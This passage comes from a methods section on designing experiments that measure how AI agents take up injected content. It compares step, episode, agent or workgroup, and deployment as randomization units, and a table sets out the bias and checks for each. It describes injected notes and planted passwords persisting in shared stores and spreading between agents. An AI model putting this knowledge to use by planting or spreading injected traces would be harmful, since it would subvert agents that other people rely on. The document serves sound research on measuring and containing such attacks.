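### Choosing among the four units

The experimenter can first check whether each measured episode can have a private copy of everything it reads and writes. If so, the episode is usually the best unit for measuring first-encounter uptake. If not, the unit has to include every agent that can read the traces it leaves. That means one agent if its memory is private, a workgroup if its members share a store, or the whole deployment if all agents share one. Randomizing each step is mainly useful for treatments that leave little trace.

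| Unit | Valid if | Main failure | Direction of bias | Cost | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | No earlier injection reaches the agent through its context or a store | Notes from thousands of other steps collect in the shared store | Uptake too low after warnings, too high after recipes | Little extra computing, but a draw and a record at every eligible step | Count injections that follow another in the same context or store |
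| Episode | No measured episode can read what another wrote | Traces survive in files, caches or memory | As for steps; starting with empty memory can bias uptake either way | A private snapshot for each measured episode | Search everything an episode can read for planted passwords before it starts |
| Agent instance, or workgroup if members share a store | Only agents inside the unit can read its traces | Control agents read notes by injected agents | Effects on other outcomes usually too small; uptake as for steps | One clean encounter per unit and round, and few draws if workgroups are the unit | Search the stores of control agents and their access logs |
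| Deployment | Deployments share no stores; if injection switches on and off, its traces fade or the experimenter removes them | Too few units, or notes that outlast the periods without injection | Effects on other outcomes too small when notes persist; any direction in a simple before-and-after comparison | Many customers or months of data | Search for old traces at the end of a period without injection |
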